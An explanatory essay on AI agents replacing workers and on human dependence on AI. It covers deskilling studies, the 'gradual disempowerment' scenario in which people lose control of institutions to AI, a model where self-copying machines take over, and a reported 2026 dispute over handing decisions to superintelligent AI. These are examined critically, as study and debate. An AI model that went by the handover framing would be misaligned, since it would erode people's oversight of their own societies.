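| Society's first-year gain if she is out of work for six months | $17,000 | −$26,000 |

A firm will replace a worker with an AI agent even if the agent is only slightly cheaper than she is. If the agent is much cheaper, the savings are large enough that society gains even if she spends half a year looking for another job. But when the firm saves very little, society can lose more from her half-year out of work than it gains from the replacement. This simple calculation leaves out the value of her free time and the distress of losing her job.

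The payroll tax makes the $53,000 agent profitable in the first place. Without it she would cost $50,000, and the firm would keep her. If she leaves work for good after the firm replaces her, the firm gains $1,000 and the government loses $4,000. Even if she values her free time at her full wage, society as a whole is $3,000 worse off. (If she finds another job at the same pay, the government gets its tax back and the loss disappears.)

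Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, and equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. For a firm that rents an agent by the month, the difference is smaller than those rates suggest. The firm can deduct both rent and wages from its taxable profit, so much of the agent's tax advantage comes from avoiding payroll tax. Some payroll taxes fund a pension or health cover for the worker, which makes them partly a form of pay.

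### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks developers put too much effort into imitating people. His 2022 essay *The Turing Trap* distinguishes machines that do what people already do from machines that let people do new things. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. A machine that successfully imitates a person can replace that person. Workers then lose bargaining power, and wealth and political influence go to those who control the machines. The trap is that the people who lose out no longer have the power to change the arrangement.

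Brynjolfsson argued that engineers, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to favour machines that imitate people. Engineers can use human performance as a convenient target, and executives can easily see which wages they would save. He asked readers to imagine an inventor in ancient Greece who automated every existing job. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from things that no ancient worker could have made.

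Agents that operate autonomously can fall on either side of his distinction. An agent that answers customers' complaints overnight replaces the people who used to answer them, while one that tests thousands of bridge designs overnight may do work that nobody would have paid an engineer to do. But removing the reviewer makes the trap more likely, because a firm that needs a person's approval to release anything still has to keep that person reasonably happy.

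### Automating past the firms' own interest

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which excessive automation can hurt the firms that do it, because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings on wages, but the sales lost when those workers stop spending are spread across all the firms in the market.

In their illustrative case, scaled so that a worker costs $100 per task, an AI does the same task for $30, saving $70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of her lost pay, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If there are seven equal firms, the one that automates loses only $5 of that. The extra cost of fitting in the AI rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each firm automates until that extra cost reaches $65, the $70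 saving minus the $5 in lost sales, which happens at 65% of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would count the full $35 loss and stop at 35%.

Compared with no automation, the firms' profit rises by about $1.60 per task at the higher rate and by about $6.10 at the lower one. Workers' average income falls by $45.50 per task at the higher rate and by $24.50 at the lower one. With a very large number of firms, each one ignores almost all of the lost sales and automates 70% of its tasks, twice the rate that would be best for them jointly. Knowing this doesn't help a single firm, because its rivals' layoffs would reduce its sales whether or not it held back.

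The basic version of the model counts wages and profits but leaves out what buyers gain when prices fall. Firms in the model produce the same amount however much they automate, and they sell all of it, so the lost spending lowers prices. Many of the buyers are the workers themselves, so the loss in real living standards should be smaller than the loss in money. Sales lost in one industry might also go to another, since the firms' owners spend their profits somewhere.

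Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme theoretical model, by Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers can't perfectly tell ordinary machines from "mutant" ones that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. Nothing like this has happened, but the model has the same weak point as the unread contracts and the overconfident AI checker, because the damage comes from the difficulty of telling good machines from bad ones.

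### What society could gain

Much of the case for unattended machines concerns work that nobody does now. Suppose a nurse in a remote clinic has time to review 30 of an agent's answers a day, and 300 people want help. With review, 30 people get an answer, and about one in 100 of those answers is wrong. Without review, all 300 get an answer, 285 of them right and 15 wrong. The unattended agent does more good overall unless a wrong answer does at least 17 times as much harm as a right answer does good. In medicine it might, so the nurse should probably review the 30 most dangerous cases and let the agent handle the rest. But requiring her to review every answer would leave 270 people without help, a harm that a list of the agent's errors would not include.

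This argument is strongest where professionals are scarce, because there are too few people either to do the work or to check it. It is much weaker for a firm that could easily afford a reviewer but would rather not pay one.

Faster research could be worth far more. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with three for laboratory work and seven for trials and approval. If agents working day and night cut the laboratory work to one year, the drug arrives two years earlier. If it saves 10,000 lives a year, arriving earlier saves 20,000 lives. The gain is limited because agents can't speed up the months it takes to see whether patients recover. Some of the gain is also possible without autonomy, because a system such as Scientist AI could suggest many of the same experiments.

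Private incentives to use agents for research may even be too weak. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, while most of the rest went to consumers. If other people can copy an agent's discovery, the agent's owner collects a small part of the benefit. A firm that bears all of its agent's errors but receives 2% of the value of its discoveries will do too little research with agents, just as a firm that bears half of its agent's errors will review its work too little.

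Competition can also pass the savings from automating routine work on to customers. If every firm in an industry can replace $54,000 of work with a $10,000 agent, none can keep its old prices for long. People who couldn't afford a lawyer or an accountant might then be able to pay for some legal or accounting help. Hadfield and Koh expect shopping agents to compare prices so easily that markets work more like the ones in textbooks. That benefit depends on the agents' mistakes being small and independent. If many agents share a bias toward the same marketplace, prices will stop reflecting what people want. Despite their warnings, Catalini and colleagues think that one person with agents could work on the scale of a new company, and that simulated practice could help people master a skill sooner.

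The optimists' best evidence is historical. Around 1900, roughly two in five American workers worked on farms, and now fewer than one in fifty do. Machines took over most of that work, yet food is plentiful and Americans earn many times what their great-grandparents did. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of Americans at work in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. As Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge, displaced workers have often eventually found better-paid work, and building data centres and power plants for AI already creates skilled jobs. If displaced workers quickly found jobs that paid more than their old ones, the model's result would reverse. Each layoff would then add to the industry's sales, and firms would automate too little.

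But "eventually" can take a long time. In Britain, wages barely rose for several decades of early industrialisation while output per worker grew. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research showing that American workers who lost their jobs suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. They also cite Autor and colleagues, who found that over the past four decades technology displaced workers faster than before, and new kinds of work did not always emerge fast enough to keep up.

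## What it means to depend on a machine for thought

People who rely on a machine can lose a skill without losing their jobs. For example, a radiologist whose computer marks the suspicious spots on every scan may get worse at finding them herself. Critics call this dependence on AI, but they use the same word for a driver who can't read a map and a student who lets a chatbot form her opinions.

### Four conditions that go by one name

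Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to do mental work. Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work instead. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence should raise doubt. A person is fully dependent on a machine if she can't do without it or can't tell when it is wrong.

Offloading, automation bias, deskilling and dependence don't always occur together. A shopping list involves only offloading. A hurried pharmacist who approves a computer's tenfold overdose that she would have caught on a calmer day shows automation bias but not deskilling. An accountant who has forgotten long division is deskilled but hardly dependent, since she could relearn it in an afternoon. An astronomer depends on her telescope, although it never took an ability from her.

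| Machine | What the user hands over | How she could notice an error | What she does without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Arithmetic | A rough estimate in her head | Works slowly on paper |
| Satellite navigation | Choice of route | Road signs, or failing to arrive | Finds a map or asks the way |
| Diagnostic aid | Spotting signs of disease | Her own reading of the scan, or the patient's later illness | Reads scans alone, perhaps worse than before |
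| Chatbot that drafts her opinions | Deciding what to think | Her own judgment | Makes up her own mind, if she still has the habit |

Someone who multiplies 48 by 52 on a calculator and sees 24,960 can tell that she pressed a wrong key, because 50 times 50 is 2,500. Checking the answer takes far less skill than working it out. But to check the diagnostic aid, a doctor needs the same skill she has stopped practising, and if she and the aid both miss a tumour, she may not find out for months.

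The chatbot is the oddest case. In one sense its user can easily do without it, because she could form a view on a new local tax by herself. But if the view it drafts is wrong, she has nothing like a driver's road signs to show her the mistake. She can only compare the draft with her own values, and after a few years of drafts she may have picked up some of those values from the chatbot.

### Skills worth having for themselves

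Some skills seem worth having regardless of what they produce. The ability to follow a long argument unaided, for example, is valuable even if a machine could summarise it faster.

Defenders of new tools usually reply that people have made this complaint before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from around 370 BCE, Socrates tells of a god who offers writing to King Thamus of Egypt as an aid to memory. Thamus answers that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves, and that readers will seem wise without being so. Defenders like this story because we know it only through Plato's writing. Thamus was probably right about memory, as few people can now recite an epic. But writing also let people compare accounts from different centuries and build proofs too long to remember, and hardly anyone would give it up to regain that memory.

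The benefits of writing outweighed its drawbacks, but the same may not be true of chatbots. Socrates also complains that a written text can't answer questions. A chatbot can, so it can do the thinking that a book leaves to its reader.

The philosopher Alva Noë gives a broader version of the reply in NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* He writes that people have extended themselves with tools since the species began, so a collapse of technology would have meant radical reorganisation at any time in history. He still takes the worry seriously. If the power grid failed for good, people would be worse off than their 19th-century ancestors, who knew how to live without it.

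### The person who has to take over

A more practical objection is that people who no longer do a job can't check the machine that does it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set this out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants. Engineers automate whatever they can because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. Usually the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge saw several problems with this:

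- Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may be clumsy when she takes the controls.
- She takes over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal running, not less.
- Even a motivated person can't keep proper watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.
- A good automatic controller compensates for a growing fault and so hides it until it is too late to act calmly.
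- The first operators of an automated plant learned the work by hand. Their successors never will.

She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

Speed makes this worse. Nicholas Carr writes on Rough Type that one morning in August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital switched on a new program with a bug in it. Its programmers took 45 minutes to find and fix it. By then the program had made more than four million deals, about 1,500 a second, and $7 billion in mistaken trades.

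People can practise for rare failures, as airline pilots do in simulators. Engineers can also build machines that don't need a person to step in when they fail. Passenger lifts once had attendants, but their skill is no longer needed because a faulty lift stops until a mechanic repairs it. This approach works when the machine can detect its own failure and stopping is safe. A diagnostic aid that misses a tumour gives the same answer as one that correctly finds nothing, so someone still has to be able to check its work.

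### Judgments a person ought to make

Joseph Weizenbaum's objection would apply even if the machine never made a mistake. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a therapist mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain things, even if they can. He distinguished calculation from judgment, which draws on values that people acquire by living a human life. A computer hasn't lived one, so he thought it should not sentence criminals or counsel the bereaved.

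This is easier to accept for some judgments than others. If the question is whether a signature is forged, a defendant would surely want the more accurate examiner. How much mercy he deserves is a different sort of question, and he might reasonably want the answer from somebody who could imagine being in his place and who has to answer for the decision. (He might also prefer a merciful machine to a harsh judge.)

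*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, offers a way to argue that people give up nothing by thinking with a machine. It imagines Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another character, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so its contents are among his beliefs. If they are right, a person who thinks with a machine is still doing her own thinking, because the machine has become part of her mind.

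But they didn't think just any object would qualify. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, and he consciously accepted its entries in the past. A chatbot on a phone satisfies the conditions about access. But trusting it automatically looks a lot like automation bias, and its user has never before considered an opinion it has just drafted for her. Unlike Otto's notebook, which nobody else edits, the chatbot can also change overnight if its developer updates it. The reply therefore works well for notes and calculators but poorly for drafted opinions. Even for Otto, it doesn't remove the dependence, since he would lose part of his mind if someone stole his notebook.

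### Trusting a machine as one trusts a surgeon

Dennett, who wanted AI systems to remain tools, worried that people would give them more authority than their competence justified. People were already starting to make life-or-death decisions on "advice" from systems whose workings nobody could follow in practice. He conceded that even experts will often have good reason to trust such a tool over their own judgment, but he thought humanlike touches encouraged excessive trust. He called these touches false advertising and wanted anyone who encouraged such trust to be held morally and legally accountable.

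One reply is that people already depend on experts they can't check, and that deferring to someone who knows better is often the most sensible use of their own judgment. A patient can't tell whether her surgeon is cutting in the right place, but she would be foolish to insist on understanding the operation before having it.

A patient's trust in her surgeon is reasonable because other people can check him. Examiners tested him, colleagues watch him work, and she can ask another surgeon for a second opinion. Some of this carries over to AI. A hospital can run a diagnostic aid on thousands of old scans and measure its error rate more precisely than any surgeon's. But a second opinion is less useful if it comes from a similar model with the same blind spot. And if the doctors who would check the aid have lost the skill, each patient may still think her trust is reasonable when nobody is left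 to justify it. Experiments can measure whether individuals lose skills, but what happens when nearly everyone relies on the machine at once is a separate problem.

### Institutions that can manage without people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing it, and without any single dramatic advance in AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

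1. Companies and governments need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars.
2. This need gives people influence beyond their formal rights. Workers can strike, taxpayers can protest, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.
3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles. An institution that makes the switch outcompetes those that don't.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them.
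5. The changes reinforce one another. Companies that earn their money from AI can use it to influence laws, and a government that lives on taxes from those companies will want to please them.
6. By the time people object, they have lost much of the influence they would need to reverse it.

Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would quickly threaten its budget. If the government later gets $10 from wage taxes and the rest from AI companies, it can wait out the same strike. Workers still have the right to strike, but striking no longer achieves much.

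*The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving the personal views of Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes how this might begin inside a company. Ball imagines a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people do, even people assisted by AI. If human managers only slow the firm down, they have a strong incentive to give up control. Across a whole economy, the market might come to serve machines' demands more than people's.

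*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single defining event. That makes it hard to prevent, because there is no one developer to stop. The prediction is just as hard to test, because almost any loss of influence could count as an early sign.

One objection to this argument is that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Retired people do little paid work, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Defenders of the argument can answer that votes count only while officials, police and soldiers enforce the result, and that machines could do those jobs too. Another objection is that AI systems that did what people asked could help them defend their interests, by reading every bill or watching every official. That would help, provided ordinary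 people's systems were about as capable as those of the companies and governments they were watching.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. People who see their influence shrinking might well interrupt it while they still can. The first steps of the argument are much better supported than the last. Firms clearly do replace people when it is profitable, but people have kept political power through earlier waves of automation. However, employers and armies still needed large numbers of people after each of those waves.

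### How shared knowledge could shrink

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes another way sensible individual choices could add up to a collective loss. It distinguishes general knowledge from knowledge of one's own situation. Each is of little use without the other. In an example from the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), an investor needs to know both how stocks differ from bonds and how soon she will need the money.

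People usually solve their own problems and add to shared knowledge through the same effort. A doctor who works through a puzzling case learns what is wrong with her patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. She has no reason to take that second benefit into account, because it goes to everyone else. If an AI agent diagnoses the patient for her, she learns what is wrong without adding to medical knowledge.

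A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. A correct decision is worth $100, and working through a case costs a doctor $15 of effort. Without the AI, she gets half her cases right. If she works through a case that the AI got wrong, she corrects it half the time. As general knowledge shrinks, the value of every decision falls in proportion. Doctors' efforts are just enough to maintain that knowledge, and if they all stop, a tenth of it is lost each year.

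| Accuracy of the AI | What her own effort adds | Does she make the effort? | Net value per case at first | Net value after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $50 | Yes | $35 | $35 |
| 60% | $20 | Yes | $65 | $65 |
| 80% | $10 | No | $80 | $34 |

The 60% AI is a clear improvement. The 80% AI is better still for almost two years, but then it falls behind the 60% one, and after eight years it is slightly worse than having no AI. Each doctor was right to stop, because carrying on alone would have cost her $15 a case and barely changed medicine as a whole. At 70% accuracy, a doctor's effort adds exactly what it costs, and above that she stops. Even the 60% AI makes the system more fragile. If a war closed the medical schools and general knowledge fell below three quarters of its old level, doctors with the 60% AI would stop too, whereas doctors without AI would carry on until it fell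 below 30%.

In the full model, general knowledge can eventually vanish even though everyone still gets excellent personal advice, but only if people cut back sharply when the AI improves. If half the doctors in the example carried on out of professional pride, general knowledge would settle at half its old level. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured how sharply people do cut back.

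The most relevant evidence so far comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, questions there fell by about a quarter compared with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Programmers presumably still had problems but solved more of them in private. The drop doesn't prove that anyone knows less, because the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company records. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn, in which case shared knowledge could grow.

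They also object to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. That assumption looks increasingly doubtful, since Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had made a breakthrough on a major mathematical problem, though a proof adds less to human knowledge if no human can follow it. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model treats each generation as a separate, identical group. Real generations overlap, so the old can teach the young, which should slow any collapse. But judging by Bainbridge's plants, this protection may not last, because experienced workers retire.

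The remedy is also hard to accept. The Stone Center summary describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents to let knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. In the example, a cap just below 70% would yield almost $70 a case indefinitely. But a government would have to order developers to make their AI misdiagnose some patients on purpose, and few patients would agree to that. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better ways of pooling what people learn would also protect against collapse, and in their model this involves no trade-off between current and future patients.

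### The November 2026 dispute

AI companies began quarreling publicly about ceding authority to machines in November 2026. On the 25th, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a view that unnamed sources called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give superintelligent AI some power to make decisions. Supporters argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer, and that, similarly, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters better than anyone.

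Other AI executives had been attacking the idea for weeks. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that curing cancer in exchange for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Ball had told a Harvard audience in October that people in the industry agree about the handover because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Similarly, an employee of a large AI company told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence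 existed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He denied believing that people should surrender free will to AI and called it "absurd" to suggest that he does. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up self-determination to get them. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI.

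He distinguished this from letting AI do whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he said he had mixed views. It would save many lives, but he thought some uses might need limits, including AI that builds its own successors and AI that destroys jobs faster than people can adapt. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

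Amodei's denial makes his own position clear, but it can't establish what Anthropic's employees believe, and the evidence about them comes from anonymous sources. The AFP article in The Straits Times notes that he didn't address some of his earlier remarks. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which is consistent with his post if he meant tasks like driving. He did defend an earlier remark that democracies might one day need autonomous weapons, pointing out that Anthropic had refused to let its current models be used for them.

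His distinction between tasks and government is useful, but hard to apply to decisions that involve both. Deciding which patient gets a donated liver, for example, is a medical task and also an exercise of public authority. If better statistics are a good enough reason to let machines drive, they might seem a good enough reason to let machines allocate livers, and later the health budget. Amodei argues against going that far by appealing to legitimacy, which, like Weizenbaum's objection, doesn't depend on how accurate the machine is. But on Kulveit and colleagues' account, a society could hand over one task after another until little government was left, without anyone having chosen that.

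In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that the denial matches Amodei's public record. He also thinks that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent systems, and that the only better plan he knows of is not to build them. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed a middle course of limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

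### Why dependence is good for business

Dependence on a tool increases demand for it, whatever harm it also does. Suppose a translator needs five hours for a document by herself and three with an AI tool. At $40 an hour, the tool is worth up to $80 a document to her. After some years her skill has faded, and she would need eight hours without it. The tool is now worth up to $200 a document to her, although it hasn't improved. Its maker has little reason to add features that would keep her in practice.

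Competition limits how much a tool's maker can charge, because users can switch to a rival's tool, but it doesn't help them work without one. Similarly, an employer that has let its experienced staff go would have to find and train new staff before it could switch its AI agents off.

In 2015, Blackmore expected people to give up their independence to digital machines because they want the benefits too badly to keep it. She compared people to the mitochondrion, once an independent cell, which a larger cell absorbed and which now supplies its host with energy. Both benefited, but the mitochondrion lost the ability to live on its own. Dennett compares dependence on machines to our need for vitamin C in food. Most mammals can make the vitamin, but our ancestors ate so much fruit that they lost this ability and came to depend on fruit.

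Dependence also makes restraint harder the longer people delay it. If a regulator finds a dangerous fault in a widely used model and orders it offline, a firm whose staff can still do the work will slow down. A firm whose staff can't do it will have to close until the model returns, and will lobby hard against the order even if it doesn't want a machine with purposes of its own.

Blackmore goes too far in concluding that people cannot control these machines. Refrigerators once depended on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but governments phased those chemicals out, largely because chemists had found substitutes. Replacing one AI model with another is fairly easy, but if all the models share a fault, the only substitute may be people who have kept up the skill of doing the work themselves.

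## Experiments on people who let AI do their thinking

Researchers can test whether people lose a skill when AI does their thinking by letting them work with an AI, then taking it away and seeing how well they do alone. People usually do better while the AI is helping, but in several experiments they then did worse without it than people who had never had it. Most of these experiments lasted only an hour or two, however, and the studies closest to ordinary working life are the hardest to interpret.

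### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The students then took a test without AI.

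KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% lower on the test. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more than those without AI and did no better or worse on the test.

A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both chatbots were excellent. The hints largely prevented the harm, but the extra 51 problems in this example did not raise the student's test score. The trial covered one school and a few weeks' material, and the chatbots ran on GPT-4, now an old model.

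An AI tutor can also help students learn more. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor, which took them through problems one step at a time. On tests straight after the lessons, students had learned about twice as much from the tutor as from the class, and in less time. Those tests don't measure how much the students remembered a month later, and Harvard students who chose a physics course may be unusually willing to work through the steps.

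### Fractions, worked through in full

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether a few minutes of help would have a similar effect on adults. They recruited Americans online to solve fraction problems for a flat fee, with no penalty for wrong answers or skipped problems. About half, chosen at random, could consult GPT-5, which already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone.

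In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who never had it. They also skipped 20% of these problems, compared with 11%. But part of the gap arose because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the AI could help weak solvers reach three. As a result, they excluded 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it.

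This could explain 13 points of the 17-point gap between the groups. Suppose weak solvers were equally common in both groups, so that about 44 of them remained among the 185 people with AI. If those 44 would have solved 20% of the last problems anyway, and everyone else 74%, the AI group would have averaged 61% even if the AI had done no harm.

Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people. This time they tested everyone on three easy fractions before anyone had AI, and used the results to decide whom to exclude. People with AI again did better at first. After it was taken away, they solved 71% of the last problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked without it. The six-point gap was smaller than in the first experiment, but still unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance. A third experiment,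 on reading comprehension, showed the same general pattern.

They also asked people how they had used the AI:

| Group | Share of the AI group | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used it mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Used it for hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Didn't use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Everyone with AI | 100% | 71% | 10% |
| Everyone without AI | – | 77% | 7% |

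The six-point gap comes almost entirely from the first row:

1. People who asked for answers scored 12 points below those without AI. They made up 61% of the AI group, so they pulled its average down by about 7.3 points.
2. People who asked for hints scored one point lower and made up 27% of the group, which took off another 0.3.
3. People who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher and made up 12% of the group, which added back about 1.4.
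4. The total is a loss of about six points.

The 12-point shortfall among people who asked for answers may not be an effect of asking for them, and the lack of a shortfall among people who asked for hints doesn't prove that hints were harmless. People who ignored the AI worked alone, just as the group without AI did, but scored 12 points higher than that group. They were probably keener or better at fractions to begin with, although the short pretest found no clear difference. The group without AI presumably contained such people too. If they are left out of both groups, people who used the AI solved about 68% of the problems and comparable people without it about 75%. Using the AI therefore probably lowered scores by about seven points on average, but nobody can tell how much of that came from the answers, because people chose for themselves what to ask.

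People without AI probably did better because they were warmed up from 11 practice problems, while many of the others had practised on almost none. The experiment took about 15 minutes, which is hardly long enough to destroy anyone's ability to do fractions. Some AI users may also have resented losing the AI and stopped trying, since they were paid the same either way. A student who loses a little practice every day for a year might lose much more than seven points, or she might catch up in an afternoon before the exam.

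### Programmers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people doing tasks closer to their real work. They recruited 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half were allowed an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

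The programmers with AI scored about 50% on average, and the others about 65%. (The paper and Anthropic's summary put the gap at 17 points, but the reported difference of 4.15 marks out of 27 is about 15 points.) Programmers with AI did worse at every level of experience. The gap was largest on debugging, the skill a person most needs when checking an AI's code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

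The AI didn't make people clearly faster either, because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| What they used the AI for | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| A few questions, then writing the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
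| Repeatedly fixing or checking code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Questions about concepts only | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Writing the code, then questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people in the bottom three rows learned about as much as programmers who worked without AI. The two with the highest scores had the AI write their code, like the four in the top row, but then asked it questions until they understood the code. These groups are tiny, though, and someone who already partly understands a library may ask better questions about it.

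The quiz came immediately after the tasks, and nobody needed Trio for their job. A programmer who expected to use it again might have paid more attention. Participants in online experiments like these can also use AI when told not to. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, a quarter or more of the people given that instruction ignored it. For the main study, Shen and Tamkin switched to another platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to cheat, and any cheating may have made their groups look more alike than they were.

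Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found more encouraging results in a longer-running study of a real workplace, *Generative AI at Work* (2025). They followed customer-support staff whose AI suggested replies. Staff with the AI resolved about 15% more problems an hour. When the system broke down, those who had used it for a while still worked faster than before they had it. They seem to have learned from the suggestions, perhaps because they had to read each one and decide whether to send it.

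### Essays and brain activity

The most famous study in this field, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), is also one of the weakest. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab measured electrical activity in the brains of 54 people while they wrote essays. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, reports that people who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some effects seemed to linger when they later wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

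The claim about lingering effects rests on the study's final session, which only 18 people attended, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Only about half of them had switched from ChatGPT to writing alone, and the rest had switched the other way. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argued that the results should be interpreted more conservatively.

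Weaker connectivity during the writing is also to be expected in people who do less of it, and it doesn't mean that using ChatGPT damaged their brains. The poor recall is easier to interpret, because people are better at remembering sentences they composed than sentences they pasted. It suggests that a student who submits a ChatGPT essay has learned little about its subject.

*PAUSE* also describes a much larger 2026 analysis, which covered 3.2 million exchanges between students and an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent far less time on the kinds of problems it could solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. The effect lasted, but nobody assigned students to use or avoid ChatGPT, so other changes in those years could have contributed.

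### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Students and programmers in these experiments failed to learn a skill. The evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Randomised trials consistently show that doctors find more growths with this help, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, although many of the extra ones are very small and removing them may not save lives.

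*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, some in the three months before their centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

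Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so they can't separate the AI's contribution to this alarming drop from that of anything else that may have changed at the same time, such as the season or the doctors' workload. In a randomised trial, those changes would affect both groups about equally, so any difference between the groups would point to the AI.

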